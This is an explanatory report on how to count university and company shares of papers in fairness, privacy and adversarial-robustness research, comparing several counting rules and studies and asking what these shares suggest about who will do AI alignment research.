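# Who publishes adversarial robustness, fairness and privacy research, and what this predicts for alignment research

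## What is a sector share, and how is it counted?

Universities, companies, nonprofit organisations and government laboratories all do research on artificial intelligence, but their shares differ greatly depending on whether one counts models or papers. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies alone built 87 (91.6%). In the same survey, academic institutions account for 68.1% of the AI publications of 2024, and companies for 11.5%.

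Adversarial robustness, fairness and privacy are three fields of machine learning that deal with whether people can trust a model. A common belief is that universities have kept most of the papers in all three, even while companies took over building models. If that is right, the three fields may help to predict who will do alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Testing the belief requires each field's sector share, the percentage of its papers credited to one kind of institution. Companies' share of the same ten papers can be 10% or 50%, depending on how one counts papers whose authors work at different kinds of institution.

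### The sectors

Many counts take their sectors from a database of research organisations. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) used one that defines academia as organisations that can grant degrees and a company as a private business that aims to make a profit.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. General counts of AI papers usually group them with all other companies. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) examined 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and found that Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba were the companies with the most papers written jointly with universities. A high company share in a sample like that is weak evidence about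 frontier developers.

Nonprofits (such as the Allen Institute for AI) and government institutes (national laboratories, and the AI safety institutes that a growing number of governments have founded) are harder to classify, because there is no agreement on which sector they belong to. Stanford HAI gives each its own sector and attributes 4.6% of AI publications to nonprofits and 12.4% to government. Yamauchi and Katsurai sort institutions into eight types and treat only "company" as industry, so hospitals, charities and weapons laboratories all count as academic. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) sorts papers from the AI section of the preprint server arXiv. It counts national laboratories, and email addresses that end in .gov or .mil, as academic, and it has no nonprofit category.

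*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on large language models, shows the effect. Six of the eight researchers work at American universities and two at national laboratories. Maganur and Kejriwal's rules count the paper as purely academic, but a scheme with a government sector would count it as joint. The choice of scheme makes little difference for AI as a whole, but it could matter a lot in a field where nonprofits or government institutes do much of the work.

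### The four fields

Adversarial robustness research studies whether models keep working when someone alters their input to make them fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint to see, and an image classifier then labelled the picture a gibbon with near certainty.

Fairness research is the study of whether systems treat groups of people unequally without justification, and how to measure and correct such treatment. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

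Privacy research in machine learning is about what models reveal about the people in their training data and how to limit it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) prompted the language model GPT-2 and recovered hundreds of passages it had memorised word for word, some containing people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses.

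*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a good example of alignment research. The team had people rank a model's answers, then trained the model towards the answers they preferred. Raters preferred the output of a small model trained this way to that of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Two wider labels overlap with these fields. AI safety research includes alignment and, in some counts, robustness, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), fairness or privacy. Responsible AI covers work on the ethical, social and legal effects of AI, usually including fairness and often privacy.

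None of the four example studies comes from universities alone. The robustness study is by Google researchers, the alignment study is by OpenAI researchers, and the other two have both company and university authors. Famous papers like these are a biased sample, and judging by them would suggest that companies run all four fields. Färber and Tampakis found that AI publications with a company author collect significantly more citations than purely academic ones, although academia still produces the vast majority of publications. Measuring each sector's share therefore requires counting papers, including the less famous ones.

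### Four counting rules

This example uses ten invented papers with four authors each. Five have only university authors. Three have a university lead and one company author. One has a company lead, a second company author and two university authors. The last has only company authors. The table gives the credit that companies receive from each group of papers under four rules.

| Kind of paper | Papers | Any author | Fractional | Lead organisation | Single sector |
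|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All university | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| University-led, one company author | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Company-led, two company authors | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| All company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Company total | 10 | 5 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Company share | | 50% | 22.5% | 20% | 10% |

Under the any-author rule, a paper counts toward every sector where at least one of its authors works. Companies get 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 of the ten papers, or 50%, and universities get 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, or 90%. The shares add up to 140% because the four mixed papers count twice.

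A fractional count divides each paper between sectors in proportion to its authors. The three papers with one company author out of four count as 0.25 each, the paper with two counts as 0.5, and the all-company paper counts as 1. Companies therefore get 2.25 of the 10 papers, or 22.5%, and universities get the other 77.5%. Since every paper here has four authors, the company share equals the company share of all authors, 9 out of 40.

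A lead-organisation count assigns each paper to the one institution that led the work. Companies led two papers (20%) and universities led eight (80%). Deciding who led requires judgement, and the usual stand-in is the first author's employer, even though a senior author elsewhere may have directed the project.

A single-sector count includes only papers whose authors all come from one sector. Of the ten papers, one is company-only (10%), five are university-only (50%), and four are mixed and count for no sector. Dropping the mixed papers from the denominator as well is an easy mistake, and it raises the company share to 17% (one in six).

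All of these figures are correct, but the counting rules suit different purposes. Universities lead companies by less than two to one under the any-author rule and by five to one under the single-sector rule. The any-author count is the natural choice for measuring how often company staff contribute to a field. Fractional counts come closer to measuring effort. The lead organisation is probably the best guide to who sets the agenda, and the single-sector count shows roughly what each sector produces without the other.

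Maganur and Kejriwal illustrate their method with a paper on socially responsible algorithms that has two authors at Arizona State University and one at IBM. Counting by any author puts it in both sectors. Fractional counting gives companies a third of it, counting by first author gives them none, and counting only single-sector papers leaves it out.

The any-author count also makes years harder to compare, because it rises with team size. Suppose that one author in ten works at a company and that authors team up at random. The chance that a paper with *k* authors has at least one company author is then 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 34% for four authors and 47% for six. The company share of papers rises by 13 points even though the company share of authors stays the same. Maganur and Kejriwal report that the average team grew from 4.4 authors in 2021 to about 5.5 in 2025. The effect is weaker in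 practice because researchers do not team up at random. In most months, joint university-company papers appeared at only 23% to 37% of the rate that random teams would produce, or about 33% to 47% after a correction for missing affiliations.

### The baseline: AI papers as a whole

A sector's share of fairness or privacy papers means little without its share of AI research in general for comparison. The newest large count of AI research is Maganur and Kejriwal's, which covers 2021 to 2025. For 2025, they gathered the affiliations of 44,832 papers and had a language model label each paper as academic, industrial or mixed. The labels were correct for 93 of 100 papers checked by hand.

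The main difficulty was missing information. For 16,462 of the 2025 papers, 37% of the total, the method found no usable affiliation. Maganur and Kejriwal therefore inspected 50 of the unknown papers from each year by hand. In the 2025 sample 62% turned out to be academic and 30% mixed, which leaves 8% for companies alone, and they distributed the remaining unknown papers in those proportions. After this step 2025 has 28,541 academic papers, 3,911 company papers and 12,380 mixed ones. That gives companies 36% by any author and 9% by single sector, and academia 91% and 64%. (The December data are incomplete, and "academia" includes the government laboratories.)

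Leaving out the unknowns gives a company share by any author of 35%, almost the same as the corrected figure. Keeping them in the total but crediting none to companies lowers it to 22%. The correction rests on 50 papers, which alone gives a sampling error of about five points either way. "Roughly a third" is therefore a fair reading, and a field would have to differ from it by quite a lot for the difference to mean anything. The corrected share stayed between 32% and 36% in each of the five years, while the yearly number of papers more than tripled.

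A fractional figure is harder to calculate because the published tables do not give the number of company authors on each mixed paper. Splitting every mixed paper evenly, as Maganur and Kejriwal do for another purpose, gives companies about 23%. The true figure may well be lower, because Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academia leads most joint papers at the two conferences they studied.

The figure for models uses another rule. Stanford HAI takes its list from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), Epoch AI labels a model a collaboration only when at least 30% of its authors come from each sector. Under that rule, the three papers in the invented set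 of ten with one company author in four would count as academic. The rule hardly affects the conclusion for models, though, because academia alone built one of the 95 models of 2025, and industry and academia together built five. Stanford HAI also counts the models by organisation, and the four academic institutions in that tally have nine credits between them, while OpenAI alone has 19.

### Venues, databases and field definitions

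Two counts that use the same rule can still disagree if they cover different papers. In Maganur and Kejriwal's corrected data for 2024, companies account for 35% of preprints when any company author counts, and 10% when only single-sector preprints count. In Stanford HAI's data, they account for 11.5% of publications. Part of the gap between 35% and 11.5% comes from the counting rule, because Stanford HAI's sector shares add up to 100%, which shares from a plain any-author count would not. The samples are also very different. Maganur and Kejriwal use one section of a preprint server, while Stanford HAI covers about 258,000 English-language publications worldwide, with journal articles as the largest group. Färber and Tampakis point out that AI researchers often prefer conferences and online archives to journals. The company share also varies by country. Companies produce about a quarter of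 American AI publications in Stanford HAI's data, more than twice the world figure.

Yamauchi and Katsurai avoided the standard databases for this reason. They found that papers from AAAI and IJCAI were missing or badly recorded there, so they extracted affiliations from the papers' own files. Joint university-company papers made up 9% of their sample (1,919 of 20,549). In Maganur and Kejriwal's corrected data, the share was 27% in 2021 and 28% in 2025. Some of this threefold difference arises because Yamauchi and Katsurai's sample goes back to 2010, and joint papers became more common only from about 2018. The rest must come from differences in venues and methods, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two.

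Finally, a sector's share can depend on which papers count as part of the field. Searching titles and abstracts for keywords is the easy way to find papers on a topic such as fairness, but Xia and colleagues gave up on it for language-model research because a relevant paper may contain none of the keywords. They had a language model read each abstract instead. Stanford HAI uses keywords for responsible AI, and found 1,521 such papers at six conferences in 2025. Its definition of robustness also covers component failures and ordinary changes in the data, so a count based on that definition would include many papers that don't involve attacks.

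If companies publish more at one kind of conference than another, as they do in fairness, a field's company share depends on which conferences are sampled. Responsible-AI papers make up about 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences in Stanford HAI's count, but 67% at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and 55% at AIES, which is about AI and ethics. Suppose companies appear on 40% of a field's papers at general conferences and 15% at specialist ones. A sample with equal numbers from both would give 27.5%. The gap between 40% and 15% is about as wide as the one between the any-author and fractional counts in the table above.

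A ranking of institutions does not show each sector's share of papers. In Xia and colleagues' data, Google ranked first or second in the number of language-model papers every year from 2019 to 2023. A company can rank that high while universities together publish far more, because there are hundreds of universities and few companies of Google's size.

### Predicting one field from others

Alignment research has a short record and unsettled boundaries, so its future mix of sectors is hard to project from its own past. The mix matters to funders deciding whether to pay for university research, and to governments that want to know whether the expertise is inside the firms they may regulate. One alternative is to look at older fields that resemble alignment. Forecasters call such a set of past cases, used to predict a new one, a reference class. Adversarial robustness, fairness and privacy are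 plausible members, since all three study how models go wrong and their papers appear at many of the same conferences.

A reference class gives a starting estimate and a usual range. Suppose 25%, 30% and 35% of the papers in the three fields had at least one company author. A prediction of 80% for alignment would then need a reason to expect alignment to differ. The shares should also be compared with the baseline for AI research in general. A field in which companies appear on 36% of papers is close to that baseline, so it has no special tie to universities. The comparison must use the same counting rule for every share. Otherwise a gap caused by the rule, such as the one between 10% and 50% in the invented set, could be mistaken for a difference between fields.

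The method has limits that better counting will not remove. It relies on only three cases, and they are not independent, because the same companies and many of the same conferences shaped all of them in the same decade. The choice of cases is also disputable, since someone who thinks alignment resembles the training of large language models more than fairness research would choose others and get a different answer. The counts alone can't show which resemblance matters. That depends on why universities kept their share of the papers, if they did, and on whether the same reasons apply to alignment.

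A share of papers also leaves out unpublished work. Stanford HAI notes that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and that several of the largest developers no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their training data. Safety research that a company keeps internal would also be missing from the count under all four rules.

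## How much fairness research do companies publish?

At conferences that specialise in fairness and AI ethics, about one paper in five has a company author, compared with about one in three across AI research. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das, Martin and colleagues, 2024) has the most thorough count. Its 2026 revision still covers only papers from 2010 to 2022. The study covers responsible AI as a whole, so not all its figures apply to fairness research.

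### The specialist conferences

Ahmed and colleagues followed the advice of scholars from several disciplines in choosing three conferences to represent responsible AI: FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and access in algorithms. Between 2018 and 2022, FAccT and AIES each published 383 papers and EAAMO published 85, for a total of 851. The team classified authors' affiliations by hand and counted a paper as industry research if any author had a company affiliation. They applied the same rule to ten leading general AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR.

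From 2018 to 2022, companies had an author on roughly 20% to 23% of the papers at the specialist conferences each year. Their share at the general conferences rose from 29% to 37% over the same period, so the gap widened from between six and nine points to between 14 and 17.

The study also reports that, of the 851 papers at the three specialist conferences, 160 had a company author and 802 had a university author. The company share is 19%, slightly under the yearly range. The two counts add up to 111 more than the number of papers, so at least 111 papers (13%) had authors from both sectors, and at most 49 (6%) had a company author but no university author. In the preprints Maganur and Kejriwal studied, about 27% of papers were joint and 9% came from companies alone, so both shares are lower at the specialist conferences.

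Counting every paper with at least one company author gives a higher total as teams grow, so Ahmed and colleagues also tried a fractional count. They split each paper equally among its authors, then split each author's part equally among that author's affiliations. If one of four authors has both a university post and a company post, that author adds an eighth of a paper to the company total. On this measure, companies doubled their share of conventional AI research, while their share of responsible AI research stayed about the same.

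They also counted how many different firms had published at each conference. FAccT had 33, AIES had 28 and EAAMO had six, while each of the ten general conferences had more than 250. This comparison is much weaker because the conferences differ so much in size. The sample has 15,226 papers from CVPR and 383 from FAccT, and a conference about forty times larger will attract more firms even if firms are just as interested in fairness.

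### The wider literature

Many papers on responsible AI appear in journals and at general conferences. To include these, Ahmed and colleagues asked eight experts for search terms, then collected every English-language, peer-reviewed paper from 2010 to 2022 in the Scopus database with at least one of more than 170 terms in its title or abstract. They found 36,022 papers. Roughly 15% or less of each year's papers had a company author, and the share was stable. Their later analysis of patents lists 3,311 company papers from this sample, which would be 9% for the whole period.

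Keyword searches catch some papers by mistake, such as one on "proportional fairness" between the users of a WiFi network. The study's team therefore also trained a classifier and ran it on two much larger collections of papers published between 2010 and 2022. One contained all 679,919 papers from 1,771 firms that hold at least one American AI patent, and the other contained all 5,265,419 papers from 100 leading universities in computer science.

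The classifier used two models. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific articles, scored each paper's abstract. XGBoost, which combines the outputs of many small decision trees, scored the title and the name of the journal or conference. The classifier labeled a paper responsible AI if the weighted average of the two scores, 70% SciBERT and 30% XGBoost, was above 50%. The training set had 7,355 papers, including 930 examples of responsible AI, mostly from the specialist conferences.

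SciBERT classified 99.3% of the test papers correctly, but a program that never used the responsible AI label would have been right about 87% of the training set, because only one training paper in eight was about responsible AI. The F1 score, which penalises both missed papers and false alarms, was 0.88 out of 1. In a hand check of 500 classified papers, 92.4% were correct. The team also retrained the classifier on journals only, on conferences only and on FAccT papers only. They then replaced it with the keyword search, and later with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, given a few dozen labelled examples. The main result was the same each time, with the leading firms devoting a smaller share of their AI research to responsible AI than the leading universities.

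Of the 519 firms that had published any AI paper, 34.5% (about 179) had at least one on responsible AI in the 13 years studied. IBM, Google and Microsoft published responsible AI research at rates comparable to those of elite universities. Weighting papers by citations left the gap between industry and academia about the same.

The study's most lopsided figure comes from this classifier, which found 10,408 responsible-AI papers written only by university authors and 391 written only by company authors, a ratio of 27 to one. The ratio leaves out joint papers, and the university collection was nearly eight times as large, so it doesn't measure each sector's share of the research. The university collection also covered every subject, and some of the papers the classifier picked out look like economics. When Ahmed and colleagues grouped the abstracts by vocabulary, the most common words in the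 group they named "equitable AI" were poverty, inequality, income and economic. If many of those papers have little to do with AI, the university total is too high. The hand-sorted conference papers don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

### How much of this is fairness?

The search terms cover much more than fairness and bias. They include explainable AI (methods for showing why a system reached its decision), privacy, carbon emissions, hate speech, misinformation, access for disabled people, "AI safety" and "value alignment". *Responsible AI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a still wider definition, with reliability and security among its search terms. It covers 17,799 articles published since 2015, with a strong focus on privacy and security. It names top universities and large Western IT companies as the main drivers of the work that uses the term "responsible AI"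 itself.

FAccT is the sample that comes closest to covering fairness alone. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) sorted the 224 papers and abstracts in the conference's 2018 to 2021 proceedings, both by hand and with statistical models of their vocabulary, and found that fairness and machine learning were the dominant topics. In the same study, some members of the community complained that mathematical definitions of fairness received too much attention. AIES covers a broader range of ethical questions, but companies' share of its papers was similar, so a fifth is a reasonable estimate of their share of fairness papers at specialist conferences.

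Companies' share of all fairness papers could be higher, because a company team that invents a new way to remove bias from a model may well prefer NeurIPS to FAccT. Ahmed and colleagues also ran their classifier on the ten general conferences. Company authors' fractional share of the responsible-AI papers there had also stayed about the same in recent years, which makes a hidden surge of company fairness work unlikely. Most of their papers dealt with technical matters such as privacy, biased data and explanation. Ahmed and colleagues report only the trend in this share, not its size, so it may be some way above a fifth.

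### What companies write about

Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of the 391 company-only and 10,408 university-only abstracts, leaving out joint papers because their topics could reflect either side. They sorted the abstracts into ten groups by vocabulary, and separately estimated how much of each abstract belonged to each of ten themes. Company papers focused on bias, algorithmic fairness, explainable AI and how people work with AI systems. University papers also covered bias, but gave more space to ethical and moral questions, accountability and the effects of AI on society. Both sectors wrote about privacy. In a simpler count of terms, companies mentioned human rights and the environment less often than universities did, and explanation more often.

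The result held when the team compared the company papers with only 400 randomly chosen university papers, so the larger number of university papers did not cause it. The economics papers might have, because universities, unlike most technology firms, employ economists and sociologists who write about inequality. University abstracts would then focus more on society even if computer scientists in both sectors had identical interests. Ahmed and colleagues found that the two sectors' topics were largely similar at the ten general AI conferences, where everyone is writing for the same audience.

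Their test on the three specialist conferences avoids this objection, because papers from both sectors passed the same reviewers there. Company-only papers used the phrases "criminal justice" and "implicit bias" less often than university-only papers, and "explainable AI" and "model performance" more often. They also used "fairness metrics" less often, which fits poorly with the idea that companies concentrate on technical fairness. These comparisons rest on at most 49 company-only papers, so a difference in any single phrase is weak evidence. Companies' preference for technical questions appears in nearly every version of the analysis and is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

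If companies prefer the technical parts of responsible AI, they probably publish a larger share of technical fairness papers than of responsible AI papers overall, and a smaller share of papers on law, policing or discrimination.

### The weight of company papers

Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three specialist conferences between 2018 and 2022 have a company author, more than twice the share among all the conferences' papers. Six of the 50 (12%) have only company authors, compared with at most 6% of all the papers. Google appears on ten of the 50 and Microsoft on nine.

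Färber and Tampakis found that AI papers with a company author get more citations in general, so fairness isn't unusual in this respect. Papers from famous employers may attract citations for reasons other than quality, and company teams may publish only their best work.

Some reports of a surge in company fairness research are based on the number of company papers rather than their share of all papers. The 2022 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, which Ahmed and colleagues cite, reported a 71% increase in one year in company co-authored papers at leading responsible-AI conferences. The number of company papers can rise that fast while their share barely changes if university output grows at a similar rate.

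### After 2022

There is less evidence for the years after 2022. Ahmed and colleagues mention in a footnote that a supplementary analysis of FAccT 2023 showed a similar trend in company participation. Two reviews of narrower subjects include papers up to 2025.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in companies handle responsible AI, based on interviews, surveys, workshops and similar methods. Two of the studies date from 2019, 37 from 2023, 49 from 2024 and 21 from 2025, up to August, when the search ended. The studies from 2023 onwards make up two-thirds of the collection and are newer than anything in the main data of Ahmed and colleagues. University researchers took part in 87% of the 161 studies and company researchers in about 20%.

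The 20% figure is good evidence that universities still write most of this literature, because one would expect a higher company share in this review. The papers study companies' own staff. Five of the nine reviewers also work at Microsoft Research, and they started from 45 papers the team already knew, which should if anything have favoured papers by company colleagues. The figure applies only to studies of people at work, because the reviewers excluded papers that merely propose a new algorithm or tool.

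Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 technical studies of how to find, correct or explain bias in software. They selected these from 1,722 Scopus results for computer-science papers that mention both software and fairness, in a search last updated in September 2025. Of the 95 studies, 82 had only academic authors and 13 (14%) had both academic and company authors. None had only company authors. The review counted research centres as academic, so the company share may be slightly low. The sample also leans towards software engineering, and half of the studies used the same public dataset of American census records, so a sample of NeurIPS papers would look different.

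The table sets these figures beside the earlier ones. All of them are any-author counts.

| Papers counted | Years | Share with a company author |
|---|---|---|
| 851 papers at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO | 2018–2022 | about 20–23% each year |
| 36,022 papers with responsible-AI keywords | 2010–2022 | about 15% or less each year |
| 161 studies of responsible-AI practice in companies | 2019–2025 | about 20% |
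| 95 studies of software fairness | up to 2025 | 14% |
| Ten general AI conferences | 2018–2022 | 29%, rising to 37% |

The general share in the last row may have stopped rising. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the number of company authors at five AI conferences has fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that joint university-company papers at AAAI and IJCAI became more common until 2020 or 2021, then less common. Among the preprints Maganur and Kejriwal studied, the company share was roughly flat from 2021 to 2025. The gap between fairness and the rest of AI widened until 2022 but probably stopped widening after that.

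The gap in company authorship between fairness research and other AI research also depends on the branch of AI used for comparison. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers 58,687 papers from 2000 to 2024 in natural language processing, which deals with text and speech. It found that 27.65% had a company author and 2.68% had only company authors. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) gives 44% with a company author for a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference in that branch. Companies appear on fairness papers slightly less often than on language papers over the long run, and half as often as on the EMNLP papers.

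### Does company money steer the field?

Counts of affiliations show who employs the authors but not who funds them. For this reason, *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* describes its figure for company presence as a lower bound. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that a researcher with both a university post and a company post may list only one of them on a paper. If the company is left out, a joint paper looks purely academic.

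Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer-science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of these professors, 49 had published at least one paper on the ethics or fairness of AI since 2015, and funding was known for 33 of them. Companies had directly funded 19 of the 33, or 58%. Even if none of the 16 whose funding was unknown had received company money, the share would be 39%. The count rose to 32 of 33 when it included company-funded doctoral or postdoctoral work and any past job at one of the companies, including internships.

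Companies also sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years, with Google sponsoring all three and Microsoft and Facebook two each. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at a large technology company. The exception featured heads of AI from big banks.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with the tobacco industry, which founded a council to pay for independent research on smoking and health. The council supported nearly 2,600 papers, which it could cite as proof of good faith. Its lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive, so much of the money went to research that did not threaten cigarette sales. Abdalla and Abdalla do not accuse technology companies of a similar plan, but they argue that even without one, professors who need grants will drift towards questions their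 funders like, and long exposure to a company's view of ethics will make that view seem natural. They think this helps explain why so much fairness research treats a social problem as a mathematical one.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), by Young, Katell and Krafft, raised the charge of corporate capture at the field's main venue. Capture here means that companies gain enough influence over an institution to steer it towards their own interests. Ahmed and colleagues cite the paper among works on how company funding and presence may shape AI research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) extends the concern to legislation, arguing that an industry facing regulation benefits from casting doubt on evidence of harm.

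People who publish at FAccT disagree about company involvement in the conference. Laufer and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 918 of its authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 answered. Company influence was one of their main worries about the conference. One respondent wanted stricter disclosure of funding and fewer company researchers among the organisers, and another feared that companies would use the work to give harmful systems "a false sense of legitimacy". Others hoped that the conference would find a way for good researchers at companies to contribute. Because the response rate was only 6.5%, the survey doesn't show how common these opinions are.

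One reply to the funding argument comes from Abdalla and Abdalla's own tables, though they don't press it. Of the 83 professors with known funding who worked on AI at the four universities, 48 had received company money, which is also 58%. Companies were funding AI departments in general, and these figures are no evidence that they sought out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla also accept that the percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the four universities are among the richest in research money.

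A more basic reply is that receiving money from a company is different from being influenced by it. Abdalla and Abdalla counted who had been paid but did not compare what funded and unfunded professors later wrote. The studies of biased results that they cite come from other fields, mainly medicine and tobacco research. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) likewise reports that earlier work on sponsorship consists of qualitative studies or cases of particular sponsors, mostly in medicine and public health, and that little research exists on how widespread sponsorship is or what effects it has.

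Ahmed and colleagues' findings about topics are mixed evidence on whether companies set the research agenda. Company authors preferred technical subjects, as the capture argument predicts. But if companies were setting the agenda, new subjects should appear in their papers first, and at the three specialist conferences companies typically took up a topic after universities had introduced it. Company papers covered four of ten topics in 2018 and seven by 2022, while university papers went from eight to ten. This is only modest evidence against capture, because companies had far fewer papers, and a small set of papers covers fewer topics and reaches them later by chance alone.

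Company authors have also published work that embarrassed their employers. Gender Shades, by Buolamwini and Gebru, found flaws in three face-analysis programs, including one from Microsoft, where Gebru was a researcher. But Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. Critics who accuse companies of "ethics washing", or doing ethics work for show, can also point out that company patents almost never cite responsible-AI papers and that several firms cut their responsible-AI teams in 2023.

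Those who accept the danger of company funding disagree about the remedy. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) argues that such funding is acceptable if independent reviewers choose the projects without knowing who applied, and if universities stop treating company grants as a measure of a researcher's performance. Abdalla and Abdalla favour sequestration, a term from medical ethics for ending or severely cutting financial ties, because they think disclosure only announces a conflict of interest. They see trade secrecy as the main obstacle to their proposal, since a university researcher who wants to test a system for bias often needs the company's permission, which requires the relationship that sequestration would end. They propose legislation to force companies to open their systems to researchers who have no ties to them.

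## How much adversarial robustness research do companies publish?

Nobody appears to have published a count of adversarial robustness papers by sector, so their company share can't be compared directly with that of fairness papers, one in five of which has a company author at the specialist conferences. Indirect evidence suggests that companies produce a small share of the worldwide literature on adversarial robustness, probably under a tenth. Their share at the leading machine-learning conferences is much larger, and may be close to their share of AI papers in general, which is about a third. Company researchers also made up at least half the author list on each of the two papers that made the field popular.

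### Who started the field

Criminals were fooling classifiers long before machine-learning researchers studied this. For decades, phishers, who build fake login pages to steal passwords, have blurred or cropped the text in their images so that software can't read it. Academic research on such tricks also began before the field's famous papers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) traces it back nearly 20 years, and the title of a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli includes the phrase "ten years after the rise of adversarial machine learning".

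The field took off after *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes too small to see could make a neural network misclassify a picture, for example by labelling a school bus as an ostrich. Three of the paper's seven authors worked at Google, two at New York University and one at the University of Montreal. The seventh, Rob Fergus, listed both New York University and Facebook. A fractional count therefore gives companies half of the paper, while a lead-organisation count based on the first author gives it to Google. Two of the seven then wrote the panda study with another Google colleague, and that paper has only company authors.

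In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) traced the research that followed. They treated robustness as one part of AI safety and used a map of science that groups papers by their citations. They found three groups of robustness papers, containing 4,406, 967 and 781 papers, and judged from samples that about nine in ten were relevant. The groups contain almost no papers from before 2014, grow slowly from 2015 and grow quickly from around 2017. The two most cited papers in these groups are by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues.

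The field is still active. A list at Waseda University has 226 entries for August 2026. A program compiles the list by comparing new preprints with an older list of papers on adversarial examples.

### The worldwide literature

The closest thing to a count by sector is ETO's *adversarial machine learning*, a page of statistics from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. It covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and credits each article to every country, organisation and company with at least one author on it. China's 8,984 articles are 27% of the total, so the total is about 33,000.

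The ten organisations with the most articles are all universities or state research academies, nine in China and one in Singapore. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads with 545 articles. Among companies, Microsoft (140), Tencent (128), Alibaba (125) and IBM (120) have the most. The counts for the top ten companies add up to 836, or about 2.5% of all articles. The number of distinct articles is slightly lower if some have authors from two of these companies.

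The true company share must be higher than that, because the list covers only ten companies. But Nvidia, in tenth place, has only 32 articles, and no company below it can have more. Stanford HAI credits companies with 11.5% of AI publications of all kinds. For companies to reach that share in adversarial robustness, at least 93 more firms would have to publish as much as Nvidia. Reaching 36%, the share of AI preprints with a company author, would take about 345. Many firms publish an occasional paper, so the company share could be 5% or even 10%, but it can't be a third.

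This estimate could be wrong because some articles lack information about their authors' employers, and because ETO's topic may be wider than adversarial robustness. The older list behind the Waseda page has 13,697 entries on adversarial examples, less than half of ETO's total, though some of that gap must come from journal articles that a list of preprints leaves out.

The growth figures also suggest that the company share is falling, if anything. Between 2019 and 2024, the yearly number of articles rose by 395% in India and 105% in China, but fell by 9% in the United States and 13% in Germany. Companies have a larger share of AI publications in the United States than worldwide, so as the field's publications shift to other countries, the company share will tend to drop even if American companies keep publishing at the same rate.

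Articles from the ten listed companies are cited more, averaging about 76 citations each, compared with about 42 for articles from the ten leading organisations. Part of the gap comes from differences between countries. American articles in the field average 43 citations and Chinese ones 26, and half of the listed companies are not Chinese. Nvidia's average of 239 also comes from only 32 articles.

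### The machine-learning conferences

Companies are much more visible at the leading conferences. The study that comes closest to measuring this for adversarial work is *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, by Hagendorff and Meding of the University of Tübingen. It covers NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR from 2015 to 2019, so it is now dated. They downloaded 10,807 papers and could search the text of 10,772. They checked the header of each paper for any of 16 academic names (such as "University" or "MIT") and 34 company names. They classified papers with names from only one list as academic or industrial, and papers with names from both as mixed.

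This method is rough. The company list includes the Vector Institute, a nonprofit in Toronto, and Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and it misses firms that aren't on it. About 10% of papers matched neither the company list nor the academic one. Another 6,632 papers (62% of the total) were purely academic, which leaves roughly 29% with a company name. The purely academic share fell by 2.9 percentage points a year, while the share with both academic and company affiliations rose by 3.6 points and the company-only share hardly moved.

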